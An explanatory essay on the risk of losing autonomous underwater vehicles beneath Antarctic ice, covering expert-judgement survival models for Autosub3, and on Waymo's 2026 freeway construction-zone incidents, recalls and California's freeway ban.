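An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet and is typically about 180 metres thick where it meets the open sea. If an AUV drops its weights underneath one, it rises until it presses against the ice, where it still has no GPS or satellite link. Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovery at almost zero. An ROV might reach a vehicle within a few hundred metres of the edge. Further in, a team that knew its exact position could try to drill down with hot water, at great expense. Sea ice is less of a barrier because an icebreaker may be able to get through it.

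Under an ice shelf, the best response to most faults is to turn round. King describes how nupiri muka does this. The vehicle spirals down directly below the ship and waits there until the crew sends an acoustic command to begin. If no command arrives, it eventually stops waiting and the crew can recover it. Once it has set off, any fault or abnormal reading sends it back to the waiting place. Marine Technology Reporter's *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* explains that in unknown territory it may be safer for the vehicle to return the way it came than to take the shortest way out.

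Before a risky mission, the Tasmanian team runs a rehearsal along the same course and has the vehicle turn back just short of the ice. This should expose wrong settings and human mistakes while the vehicle can still surface. The team then sends it under the ice for increasing distances. In 2019, its vehicle nupiri muka went 200 metres under the Sørsdal ice shelf in East Antarctica, then 500, then 700. A year later, the team increased the distance from 1 kilometre to 30 under sea ice near Thwaites Glacier.

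These precautions cannot make turning back as dependable as dropping weights. A disabled vehicle can still float up, but to travel 15 kilometres from under a shelf to open water, it needs a working motor, enough battery and a good estimate of its position. The original fault may have taken away any of these.

### Vehicles that carry on when the fibre breaks

WHOI tried to combine the pilot's view with the AUV's freedom of movement in Nereus and its successor for polar work, Nereid Under Ice. Both carry batteries, so they need only an optical fibre for video and commands. The fibre on Nereid Under Ice is 20 kilometres long and a quarter of a millimetre thick, according to WHOI's *HROV Nereid Under Ice*. It unreels as the vehicle moves, so the ship can drift with the ice without dragging the vehicle along.

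Such a thin fibre breaks often, and the designers planned for that. Three of the eight dives in the 2009 Nereus trials ended because the fibre failed. On one dive, a steel cable twisted, spinning the weighted unit that hung from it, and the fibre tangled around the unit and snapped. The crew ended the dive with an acoustic command. On another, the fibre failed after two hours on the bottom, and the onboard mission controller brought Nereus to the surface by itself.

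Nereid Under Ice cannot rely on floating to the surface when it is under ice, so it has to travel back to its ship. During its first polar trials, in 2014, its fibre-optic cable eventually failed on three of four dives. Each time, the crew steered it back with a series of short acoustic commands (*Preliminary Polar Sea Trials of Nereid-UI*). The vehicle had gone no more than 800 metres from the ship, well within range of those commands, so the returns are weak evidence that it could navigate back on its own from 20 kilometres.

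In 2012, five experts estimated the chance of each of 113 possible failures of an autonomous underwater vehicle. *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) combined these into a chance of losing the vehicle on a 20-hour trip under ice. The more optimistic estimates gave 55% and the more pessimistic gave 91%. The vehicle then survived its first 16 missions, which lasted about 55 hours in total. Its chance of lasting that long would have been about 11% at the optimistic failure rate and about 0.1% at the pessimistic rate. Both sets of risk estimates therefore seem too high, although most of the missions were short and several only tested launch and recovery.

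Brito and Chang conclude the opposite, that the pessimists did better, but their comparison contains an error. They count 15 of the 16 missions as successes and correctly calculate a 38% probability of exactly that result. They then treat 38% as the vehicle's success rate, which would mean that only about six of the missions succeeded.

### Autosub2, ABE and Nereus

Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent Autosub2 under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. On its first trip, it went 25 kilometres in and came back. On its second, it became trapped beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from open water. The team knew its exact position from its beacon but could not reach it (National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*).

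*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that a technical failure caused the loss, but the inquiry could not identify which one because nobody could examine the vehicle. It considered a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. If it was an abort command, the system meant to save the vehicle may have caused its loss. The inquiry also judged that the original fault most probably arose in manufacture or assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%) and design (14%). These percentages are estimates that a group of experts discussed until they agreed, a method that Griffiths and Trembanis warn is open to groupthink.

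A later incident makes the abort explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. In July 2005, during trials of the next vehicle, Autosub3, bad wiring joints disrupted its internal network and it aborted to the surface, where the crew could pick it up because the trials were in open water.

Strutt found that the engineers had followed sound practice but had no formal procedure for assessing risk, and called this a major management weakness. By 2007, only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf. One was lost on its first such mission, and the other, Autosub2, was lost on its second. Before sending Autosub3 under the ice, the centre developed a formal way to calculate the risk of losing it.

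A vehicle can disappear in open water too. WHOI's Autonomous Benthic Explorer, or ABE, was 15 years old and had come out of retirement because its replacement was busy elsewhere. On 5 March 2010, off Chile, it reached the sea floor at about 3,000 metres to begin its 222nd dive. It dropped its descent weights and levelled off, and then both its acoustic transponders fell silent. ABE had several independent systems for returning to the surface, but none of them worked. WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010) suggests that one of the glass spheres that kept it buoyant may have imploded. The shock would have made the others implode and wrecked all the return systems at once. WHOI had no wreckage to confirm this, but the explanation fits the sudden silence, and it shows that independent backups are little help when one event can destroy them all.

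The evidence of what happened to Nereus is much stronger. On 9 May 2014 it was working 9,990 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, near New Zealand, with a pilot in control, when all five video feeds went black. The crew was disappointed but not alarmed, because the same thing had happened at the end of every dive on the expedition (WHOI's *FAQ* (2014)). They expected the weights to drop and posted lookouts. Nearly 13 hours after the feeds went black, white fragments appeared on the surface, and the crew identified them as parts of the vehicle.

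The noise that a team member had heard while below decks, at about the time contact ended, now made sense. It was two loud sounds followed by a burst of pops, like popcorn. The noise and the debris both point to an implosion. Pratt (2014), in *R.I.P. Nereus*, says it probably began in one or more of the ceramic spheres that provided buoyancy. UNOLS (2014) outlines three reviews of the loss, including one that assigned probabilities to the parts that could have imploded. As with Autosub2, investigators had to weigh possible causes because most of the vehicle was out of reach.

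Nereus had a pilot and live video until the moment it failed, but neither prevented its loss. A cable lets people correct bad decisions, but it can't protect a vehicle from a structural failure that is over in seconds. On present evidence, the losses of ABE and Autosub2 also began with hardware, so a pilot might not have saved them.

### Ran, before and after

In 2022, the autonomous underwater vehicle Ran spent 27 days mapping the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. It travelled more than 1,000 kilometres and went as far as 17 kilometres under the ice, sometimes working for over 24 hours without contact (University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*). Its team built up to the hardest missions gradually. The first dives stayed near the sea floor and outside the ice, and the team used what they learned to plan longer trips. They sent Ran close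 to the underside of the ice only at the end, and it took its most valuable measurements there.

The team returned in January 2024 to look for changes, and Ran repeated one of its earlier dives under Dotson. On the last mission of the expedition, Ran did not appear at the meeting point, and searches with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones found nothing. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration thinks Ran is very likely still under the shelf. Nobody knows what went wrong, but Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspected that Ran got into difficulty and that something then stopped it from getting out.

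By then Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice, which Wåhlin says had given the team confidence. That record was evidence, but it was not enough to show that the danger was small. If the chance of loss had been 7% per mission, Ran would still have had about a one in twenty chance of completing 40 in a row. Building up in stages is a good way to find wrong settings and learn the terrain, but it is much less useful against a rare fault that could appear on any dive.

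Wåhlin said the team had known that such a loss was possible, and even a likely end for Ran, and that she preferred it to letting the vehicle gather dust in a garage (University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*). The team therefore does not seem to have assumed that a good record made the vehicle safe. Ran had cost 38 million Swedish kronor, but it was insured, and the data could not be obtained in any safer way. Accepting a high risk under those conditions is compatible with calibrated trust.

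The university has ordered a replacement, Ran II, for delivery this winter, using insurance money and a large donation. It will have the same capacity as Ran but better navigation and, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, more robust decision support for emergencies. Both changes are sensible, but we can't tell whether they would have saved Ran because the cause of its disappearance is unknown.

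Autosub Long Range has covered more than 40 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf (National Oceanography Centre, *Understanding Ice Loss*). In July 2026, *A robot swarm is on a mission to map Greenland's perilous ice* (Tatalović, 2026) described a later expedition to survey the boundary between Greenland's glaciers and the sea with a group of robots. One of them is an Autosub Long Range vehicle popularly known as Boaty McBoatface, which is named in the title of a companion article, *Boaty McBoatface and pals’ perilous mission* (Camp, 2026).

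An Argo float rises and sinks to measure the water, but it cannot steer and drifts with the currents. One such float spent eight months under the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves in East Antarctica, out of satellite contact (Inquisitr's *A small robot disappeared under the Antarctic ice for eight months*). It measured temperature and salinity from the sea floor to the ice every five days, and the scientists received the results once it was back in open water. The float needed none of the navigation that Ran depended on, but its operators could not control where it went or plan its way out.

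## Calculating the risk of losing a vehicle under the ice

After Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, the inquiry recommended that its owner, Britain's National Oceanography Centre, adopt a formal process for managing risk. The centre applied that process in January 2009, when scientists wanted to send Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, beneath Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. The glacier was losing ice increasingly fast, probably because sea water was melting its floating end from below, and nobody had taken measurements in the water underneath.

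Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, describe the main steps. The vehicle's owner sets the highest probability of loss it will accept. The lead scientist lists the missions, with the distance each will cover in open water, under sea ice and under the ice shelf. Engineers then estimate the probability of losing the vehicle during these missions. If the estimate is below the limit, the owner authorises the missions. If it is above, the engineers and the scientist try to make the missions safer, and drop them if they cannot.

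The director of the centre, acting as the owner, accepted a 10% chance of losing Autosub3 for the smallest set of missions and up to 23% for the largest. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that this limit is a financial judgement based on what the vehicle cost to build and run, how much use the centre has already had from it, and the owner's appetite for risk.

### Asking outsiders about old faults

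The engineers could not measure the risk directly, because that would have required a long record of similar missions under ice, including some losses. Autosub3 had made about 40 missions, all in open water, and had come back from every one. But in 2,184 kilometres of travel it had developed 67 faults, or about one every 33 kilometres. Mechanical problems caused 20 of them and human error about a tenth. The rate was high partly because most of these missions were trials that put the vehicle under severe strain.

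The engineers therefore needed to know how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss somewhere more dangerous. Griffiths had first made these judgements alone, treating each fault as either certain to cause a loss or harmless. Critics objected that one person who worked closely with the Autosub team should not make them all.

For the new estimate, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, recruited ten specialists from outside the centre, with between 18 months and 24 years of experience. Eight of them answered the version of the questionnaire that the centre used. For each of 63 faults, they estimated the probability of loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also scored their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5 and could explain their reasoning. (The centre's own experts judged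 the other four faults, which came to light later.)

The experts' answers differed widely. For an ice shelf, one expert's estimates averaged 0.07 and another's 0.39. The experts also disagreed about how much the surroundings affect the risk. One expert's average was about 150 times higher under an ice shelf than in open water, while another's was less than five times higher.

The experts disagreed partly about the risk itself and partly because they had imagined different events. Once, the crew found a loose rudder and tail fin before launch and fixed them on deck. Six experts put the chance of loss below 1%, but the other two gave much higher figures because they assumed nobody had noticed the problem until the vehicle was under way. Brito and Chang report that when experts considered a network failure near a coast, some pictured the vehicle washing up on a beach and others hitting rocks.

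Brito and colleagues listed 16 points on which they wanted experts to reconsider or complete their answers, but their risk estimate for the campaign used the first answers. Every existing figure they questioned looked too high, and they expected the revisions to lower the risk. Checking only those figures would bias the result, because an expert who had overlooked a danger would not be asked to reconsider.

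### Pooling the answers

To combine the experts' answers for a fault, the team multiplied each probability by that expert's confidence score, added up the results and divided by the sum of the scores:

pooled probability = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose one expert estimates 0.1 with a confidence of 4 and another estimates 0.6 with a confidence of 1. The pooled figure is (0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.2, much closer to the confident expert's answer. Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident experts are more accurate. Brito and colleagues cite evidence that technical expertise does not predict how biased a person's estimates are, so the weights are open to doubt.

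The choice of formula made a large difference to the estimated risk. For one real fault, which sent the vehicle off in an uncontrolled direction, the experts' estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Their weighted average was just under 0.5. A logarithmic method, which multiplies the estimates together instead of adding them, gave about 0.25. The team rejected that method because a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. In open water, that would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults.

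The experts seemed to fall into two camps, so the team also pooled the optimists' and pessimists' estimates separately. For ice shelves, it classed two experts as optimists and six as pessimists. The division was rough, since one pessimist's estimates averaged only 0.07 while one optimist's averaged 0.20. The optimists were not always the more hopeful group. When a recovery line came loose and jammed the propeller, they put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 98%, compared with the pessimists' 83%.

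### From faults to a chance of survival

The next step was to turn these separate judgements into the chance of completing a mission of a given length. The team adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some of them leave a study alive. In the ordinary method, each death lowers the estimated chance of survival, and it lowers it more when few patients remain in the study. Autosub3 had never "died", so the team replaced each death with the probability that a fault would have caused a loss:

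*S*(*r*) = product of (1 − *P*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ) for every fault that occurred before distance *r*

Here *S*(*r*) is the chance of surviving to distance *r*, *P*ᵢ is the pooled probability that fault *i* would cause a loss, and *n*ᵢ is the number of records that extend at least as far as that fault.

In an invented example, faults end three of five missions, at 10, 30 and 60 kilometres. The other two finish without a fault, at 40 and 100 kilometres.

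| Fault at | Missions that got this far | Chance the fault would cause a loss | Multiply by | Chance of surviving beyond this point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 km | 5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 km | 4 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 60 km | 2 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.95 | 0.81 |

The fault at 60 kilometres is half as dangerous as the one at 30, but it lowers survival by the same proportion because half as many missions got that far. Estimates for long distances therefore depend on very few missions.

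On the optimists' curve for Autosub3 under an ice shelf, the chance of survival fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 kilometres but by only 0.02 over the next 70, because the most dangerous faults tended to appear early.

### Why a watched start lowers the risk

Running a vehicle in open water before sending it under the ice lowers the risk of losing it, even though the vehicle becomes no more reliable. The first kilometres are the riskiest, and the crew can recover the vehicle if it fails there. Suppose the vehicle in the example has to travel 80 kilometres under an ice shelf. If it goes straight under, its chance of survival is 0.81, so the risk of loss is 19%. If it first completes 20 kilometres in open water while the crew watches, its chance of reaching 100 kilometres in total is 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.90, so the risk of loss is about 10%.

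The Kaplan-Meier curve falls in steps, and on the flat stretches between them it shows no risk at all. To calculate the effect of a watched start, the team therefore fitted a smooth curve called a Weibull distribution:

*S*(*r*) = exp(−(*r* ÷ *a*)ᵇ)

The number *a* sets the distance scale. If *b* is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further, so monitoring is most useful over the first stretch.

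Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, who led the science, had asked for at least three missions 30 kilometres under the shelf and back. He also wanted three that went 60 kilometres in. Sea ice in front of the glacier would add 30 kilometres each way. The table compares the director's limits with the first estimates from the Kaplan-Meier curves, and shows how long the team thought it would need to monitor the vehicle at the start of a mission.

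| Missions under the ice shelf | Director's limit | Optimists' first estimate | Pessimists' first estimate | Watched start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three short, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Three short, with sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Three short and three long, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Three short and three long, with sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

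Even the optimists' first risk estimates were more than double the limits. Engineers had redesigned an actuator that failed on one earlier mission, so they removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten 5-kilometre missions without a fault. Then they lengthened the watched start until each estimate met its limit. They calculated that a 48-kilometre start would cut the risk for the smallest set from 10% to about 4%, but they considered that an unnecessary use of ship time.

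The final estimates came only from the optimists' model, so the case for going under the ice depended mainly on the judgement of two of the eight experts. The team did not publish what the pessimists' figures would have been with the same precautions.

The calculation also seems to leave out part of each journey. The watched start comes before the vehicle goes under the ice, so a mission with a 28-kilometre watched start and 60 kilometres under the shelf ends at 88 kilometres. But the estimated risk falls so steeply as the watched start grows from 28 to 48 kilometres that the team must have counted it as part of the 60. If all 60 kilometres under the ice were counted, the risk for the smallest set would be roughly 16%, which is above the director's limit.

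### The collision on mission 431

Pine Island Bay was unusually free of sea ice when the ship arrived. The team decided to begin with the short missions and then attempt the long ones. After a test in open water, Autosub3 completed all three short missions.

Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues (2012) report in *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* that each mission began with five hours in open water, during which the crew could follow the vehicle's progress and order it to abort. The crew lost all contact once the vehicle was more than 5 kilometres under the ice. The ship left to do other work and returned to the meeting point at the programmed time.

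Mission 431 was the first of the long missions. Autosub3 was following the underside of the ice when it rose into a crevasse and hit the side wall, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*. It was about 55 kilometres from open water. The software ended the mission early, and the vehicle got out of the crevasse and returned to the ship. The collision damaged its nose, some sensor pipework and a connector, all of which the crew could repair.

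The same mission had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on the sea floor. Warm water has to pass over this ridge to reach the place where the glacier begins to float, so the ridge's shape affects how fast the ice melts. Jenkins asked for two more missions to map it, each covering about 100 kilometres under the ice. The team had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again after nearly losing it.

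Three of the centre's own experts, including Griffiths, estimated that a fault like the one on mission 431 had a 58% chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added this estimate to the model and calculated that, with the vehicle watched for the first 48 kilometres, the risk of loss was about 5% for each new mission, or 9% for the two together. The director authorised both missions.

The near-loss had hardly changed the estimate. Figures from before the campaign imply a risk of about 5% for a long mission after the same monitored start. In the survival formula, even a very serious fault is only one record among dozens, and every mission without a fault lowers the estimated risk.

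The team's figure of 9% for both missions was also too low. The published curve, with *a* at 3,055 kilometres and *b* at 0.57, gives 5% per mission only if the 48 watched kilometres are part of the 100. If the vehicle travels 100 kilometres under the ice after the watched start, the risk is about 8% per mission and 15% for both. The watched start was also probably shorter than 48 kilometres. At its usual speed of 1.7 metres per second, Autosub3 would cover about 31 kilometres in five hours, which raises the combined risk to about 17%. That is nearly double the figure the team reported, though the decision might have been the same, because the director had accepted 20% for the full set of short and long missions.

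The changes to the mission plans were a better reason to continue. On both new missions, Autosub3 would follow the sea floor instead of the ice, so it would not repeat the manoeuvre that had taken it into the crevasse. On one of them, it would also turn back if the gap between the sea floor and the ice became too small. The crew first sent the repaired vehicle on a 27-kilometre test in open water and found no faults. The 9% figure did not include the effect of the new plans or the test result.

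Autosub3 completed both missions. On 31 January 2009, its range and bearing appeared on a laptop aboard the ship. The technical team "breathed a collective sigh of relief", according to *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009). In six missions, it had covered 510 kilometres under the ice in 94 hours.

### How much one survival can show

Brito and Griffiths attribute Autosub3's survival to its good reliability, but one campaign is weak evidence for that. The vehicle had an 80% chance of coming back if the risk of losing it during the campaign was 20%, and a 50% chance if the risk was 50%. Its return therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1. As with Ran, a run of safe returns does not rule out a high risk. Even if the risk were 39% per mission, a vehicle would complete six in a row about one time in twenty. The centre had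 one vehicle and six missions under the ice to judge from, whereas driverless taxi companies have millions of miles of driving.

Luck may also have played a large part. The centre estimated that a fault like the one on mission 431 was more likely to end in a loss than in a safe return.

The number of faults is more informative than the vehicle's survival, which is a single outcome. Autosub3 travelled about 890 kilometres on its eight missions in Antarctica, including the two tests. At the rate seen in its earlier trials, it should have developed about 27 faults, but the team entered only two in the model. The vehicle may have become more reliable, or the trials may have been unusually hard on it. The team may also have counted differently, since it noted minor failures on the first test mission but entered none of them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the trial record overstated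 how often ordinary faults would occur.

That record had a more serious weakness in the other direction, because all 67 faults came from open water, where there was no ice to hit. The experts could estimate how dangerous a known fault would be under an ice shelf, but nobody had asked them how often the ice itself would cause a new one. The original model left out the kind of event that nearly ended the campaign.

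### Extending and testing the experts' judgements

The centre used the optimists' model again when it sent Autosub3 back to Antarctica in 2013. The expert estimates were harder to reuse under sea ice, where conditions vary widely. The panel had considered one case, in which ice up to 2 metres thick covered half the surface and the support ship could break through it. In principle, every other combination of ice and ship would need a new panel.

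To avoid this, Brito and Griffiths built a Bayesian belief network in *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* (2016). The network is a set of linked factors, each with a table of probabilities for its outcomes under every combination of inputs. The user enters the thickness of the ice, how much of the surface it covers and the ship's ice-breaking class. One part estimates how fast the ship could get through the ice to reach the vehicle, and another estimates how vulnerable the vehicle would be. The network combines these with the panel's original estimate to produce a new probability of loss for each fault, which then goes into the same survival formula. The result should be close to the open-water estimate when the ice is thin and scattered, and should approach the ice-shelf estimate when the ice is thick and unbroken and the ship has little ice-breaking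 ability.

The network makes the original judgements useful in more places, but it cannot correct them. If the panel overestimated the danger of a fault, that error affects every new estimate. The tables that adjust for ice and ships also depend on expert judgement.

Nereid Under Ice, the hybrid vehicle from Woods Hole, did better than both its optimistic and its pessimistic forecasts. Brito and Chang compared the forecasts by converting both to five-hour missions. The most likely result was then 13 successes in 16 missions under the optimistic forecast and 9 under the pessimistic one. The vehicle achieved 15. A software error cut the other mission short, but the vehicle was not lost. The optimistic forecast was closer, partly because many of the missions were short.

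Brito and Chang rely on the faulty comparison described earlier when they recommend pessimistic estimates for a vehicle's first missions in an extreme environment. Caution may be wise when nobody knows which group is right, but it can also delay or prevent important research. If the centre had followed this advice in 2009, Autosub3 might never have gone under Pine Island Glacier, and the ridge would have been discovered later.

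In *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (2020), Loh, Brito and colleagues criticise existing methods for concentrating on the vehicle and neglecting the organisation that runs it. The Autosub3 model included human error that had already caused a fault, but its estimate would not change with the crew's experience or with time pressure to finish before the ship had to leave.

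## Limiting where a driverless car may go, and what happens when the limits fail

After Autosub3 hit the ice beneath Pine Island Glacier, its team sent it back on routes that followed the sea floor. Companies that run driverless cars also reduce risk by controlling where the machine goes. By keeping its cars within an operating domain, a set of permitted roads and conditions, a company can carry passengers before its software can handle every road and every kind of weather. Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed areas of freeway roadworks at least 24 times, and the company changed its software or its limits three times without solving the problem.

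### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. It first works out where the car is and what is around it. Waymo's cars do this using a detailed map with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A camera can read a sign but may work poorly in glare, while radar measures speed well in fog but gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough.

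The software then predicts what other road users may do. A car in the next lane might stay there or cut in, and a person at the kerb might wait or step out. Finally, the software compares paths the car could follow over the next few seconds and picks one, trading off safety, traffic law and progress. A Mars rover also ranks paths across a map, but its obstacles are rocks, so it does not have to predict their movement.

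An invented example shows how this process can send a car into roadworks. Suppose the planning software gives every path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Traffic ahead brakes sharply, so staying in the lane carries a penalty of 30 for the risk of a collision. The next lane is empty because a road crew has closed it with cones. Driving in a closed lane carries a penalty of 100, which the software multiplies by its estimate of the chance that the lane is closed. If that estimate is 90%, the penalty is 90, and the car stays in its lane and brakes. If the sensors have detected only a couple of cones, so that the estimate is 20%, the penalty is 20 and the car moves into the roadworks.

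Better recognition would not help if the designers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane too low. With a penalty of 30 instead of 100, even a car that was 90% sure of the closure would drive in, because the expected penalty of 27 is less than 30. Raising the penalty also has a drawback, because a car that treats every stray cone as a closed lane will brake hard for no reason in fast traffic. Real planning software is much more complicated, and software that has learned to drive from examples may not contain explicit penalties.

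### Keeping a car inside its limits

A company enforces most of an operating domain before the car sets off. The car can plan a route only along roads that the company has mapped and approved, so the company can keep cars off a road by removing it from the approved map. It can also approve a type of road for only some vehicles or trips. Jacobs reported in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that when Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, it matched passengers with a freeway route only if that was clearly faster.

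Weather changes faster than the road network, so staff need a way to shrink the domain at short notice. Waymo describes two ways of doing this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026). It used "weather-related operational controls" and changed the maps to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. Waymo owns all the cars and applied the new limits to every one of them on the day it made the decision.

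These methods work only if someone knows about the hazard in advance. If a crew starts work early or moves its cones to another lane, the map is wrong until someone corrects it. The car then has to recognise the edge of its domain with its own sensors and software, even though the domain was supposed to allow for that software's weaknesses.

### Stopping when the car cannot continue

When a Level 4 car develops a fault or reaches the edge of its domain, it must come to a safe stop, a state SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". On a city street this usually means pulling over to the kerb, or stopping in the lane if there is no space.

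Perseverance can almost always stop safely because nothing is coming up behind it, but a car that stops on a public road becomes an obstacle. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show that drew more than 100,000 people to the city's waterfront, robotaxis blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours (Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). One car drove over an exploding firework and stalled at the next intersection with a passenger inside. Each car may have been following a rule that is sensible for a single vehicle in difficulty, but if a whole fleet follows it at once, the stopped cars can block traffic across a district.

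Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car that brakes hard on a dry road needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 60 metres from 65 mph. A driver following at 65 mph who takes a second and a half to react needs more than 100 metres to avoid hitting a stopped car. The hard shoulder is the obvious place to stop, but roadworks often close it.

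A car that has entered a closed area has no good option. If it stops, it may be in the path of a construction lorry. If it keeps going, it may meet workers on foot. To return to the open lanes, it has to cross a line of cones into fast traffic. Remote assistance is also less useful here, because a car at 70 mph travels about 31 metres each second it waits for an answer.

### Building the surroundings to suit the machine

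Some operators avoid these problems by controlling the surroundings. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track, and signalling keeps the trains apart, so a train can stop almost anywhere without another running into it.

Iron-ore mines in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks since the late 2000s. Mines cannot enclose the trucks' routes in tunnels, so they rely more on rules. They typically keep pedestrians out of the trucks' area and fit every other vehicle there with a transmitter that reports its position. When a haul road closes, controllers mark it as closed on the map the trucks use. The trucks therefore need far less ability to interpret their surroundings, but they depend on everyone on the site following the rules.

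In both cases, the organisation that runs the machines also decides who may enter and when to close a route. The machines' good records are evidence that they work well under these controls, but little evidence of how the same software would perform on a public street.

Of all public roads, a freeway seems most like a metro track, because traffic on each side moves in one direction and there are no crossings and normally no pedestrians. But the highway authorities and police who control it can close a lane or hold back traffic without telling Waymo.

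### Expecting freeways to be easy

For years, the industry assumed that freeways would be easier than dense cities, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Some evidence supported this assumption. Most freeway driving consists of staying in a lane and keeping a safe distance, and Understanding AI reports that by 2013 the Google project that became Waymo could already drive on freeways under an employee's supervision. But the employee could deal with the occasional closed lane, so this success was weak evidence that the software could manage without supervision.

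Waymo took another twelve years to open driverless freeway rides to the public. To prepare, it carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It also tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation to collect enough examples of unusual events such as crashes and system failures. Public rides began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Using freeways could halve some trip times, but Semafor's *Waymo's self-driving cars to operate on highways for first time* (2025) noted that accidents there were more likely to be deadly.

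### Twenty-four entries into closed roads

The first known entry came five months later, on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo gives these details in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall notice it filed in June and amended in July. The construction was planned, so in principle Waymo could have put the closures on its maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

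The improvements did not prevent a worse episode in the Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. Police chased the car until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

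Waymo paused freeway rides in all four areas where it then offered them, and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, every car it had that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides came back gradually from late July, when Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*. In September, Waymo added freeway rides in Austin, Texas.

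From 1 October, the cars entered closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists eight incidents up to 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. On 6 November, Waymo tightened its limits on where the cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that a crew had marked off with cones.

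| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What followed |
|---|---:|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo narrowed its operating limits |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo withdrew nationwide and recalled more than 4,400 vehicles |

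The entries came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a set of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead others, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at roadworks. The advantage of shared software is that Waymo could correct every car within two weeks once it had a remedy.

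Clustering makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Suppose a closure that misleads the cars turns up about once a month on average. Even if a software update made no difference, the cars would go a month without an entry about 37% of the time. It would take roughly three months without an entry to bring that chance down to about 5%, where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Waymo expanded to Austin less than three months after it began returning to freeways. It may have had stronger evidence from simulations and supervised tests, but the October entries show that whatever evidence it had was not good enough.

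### California's order

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

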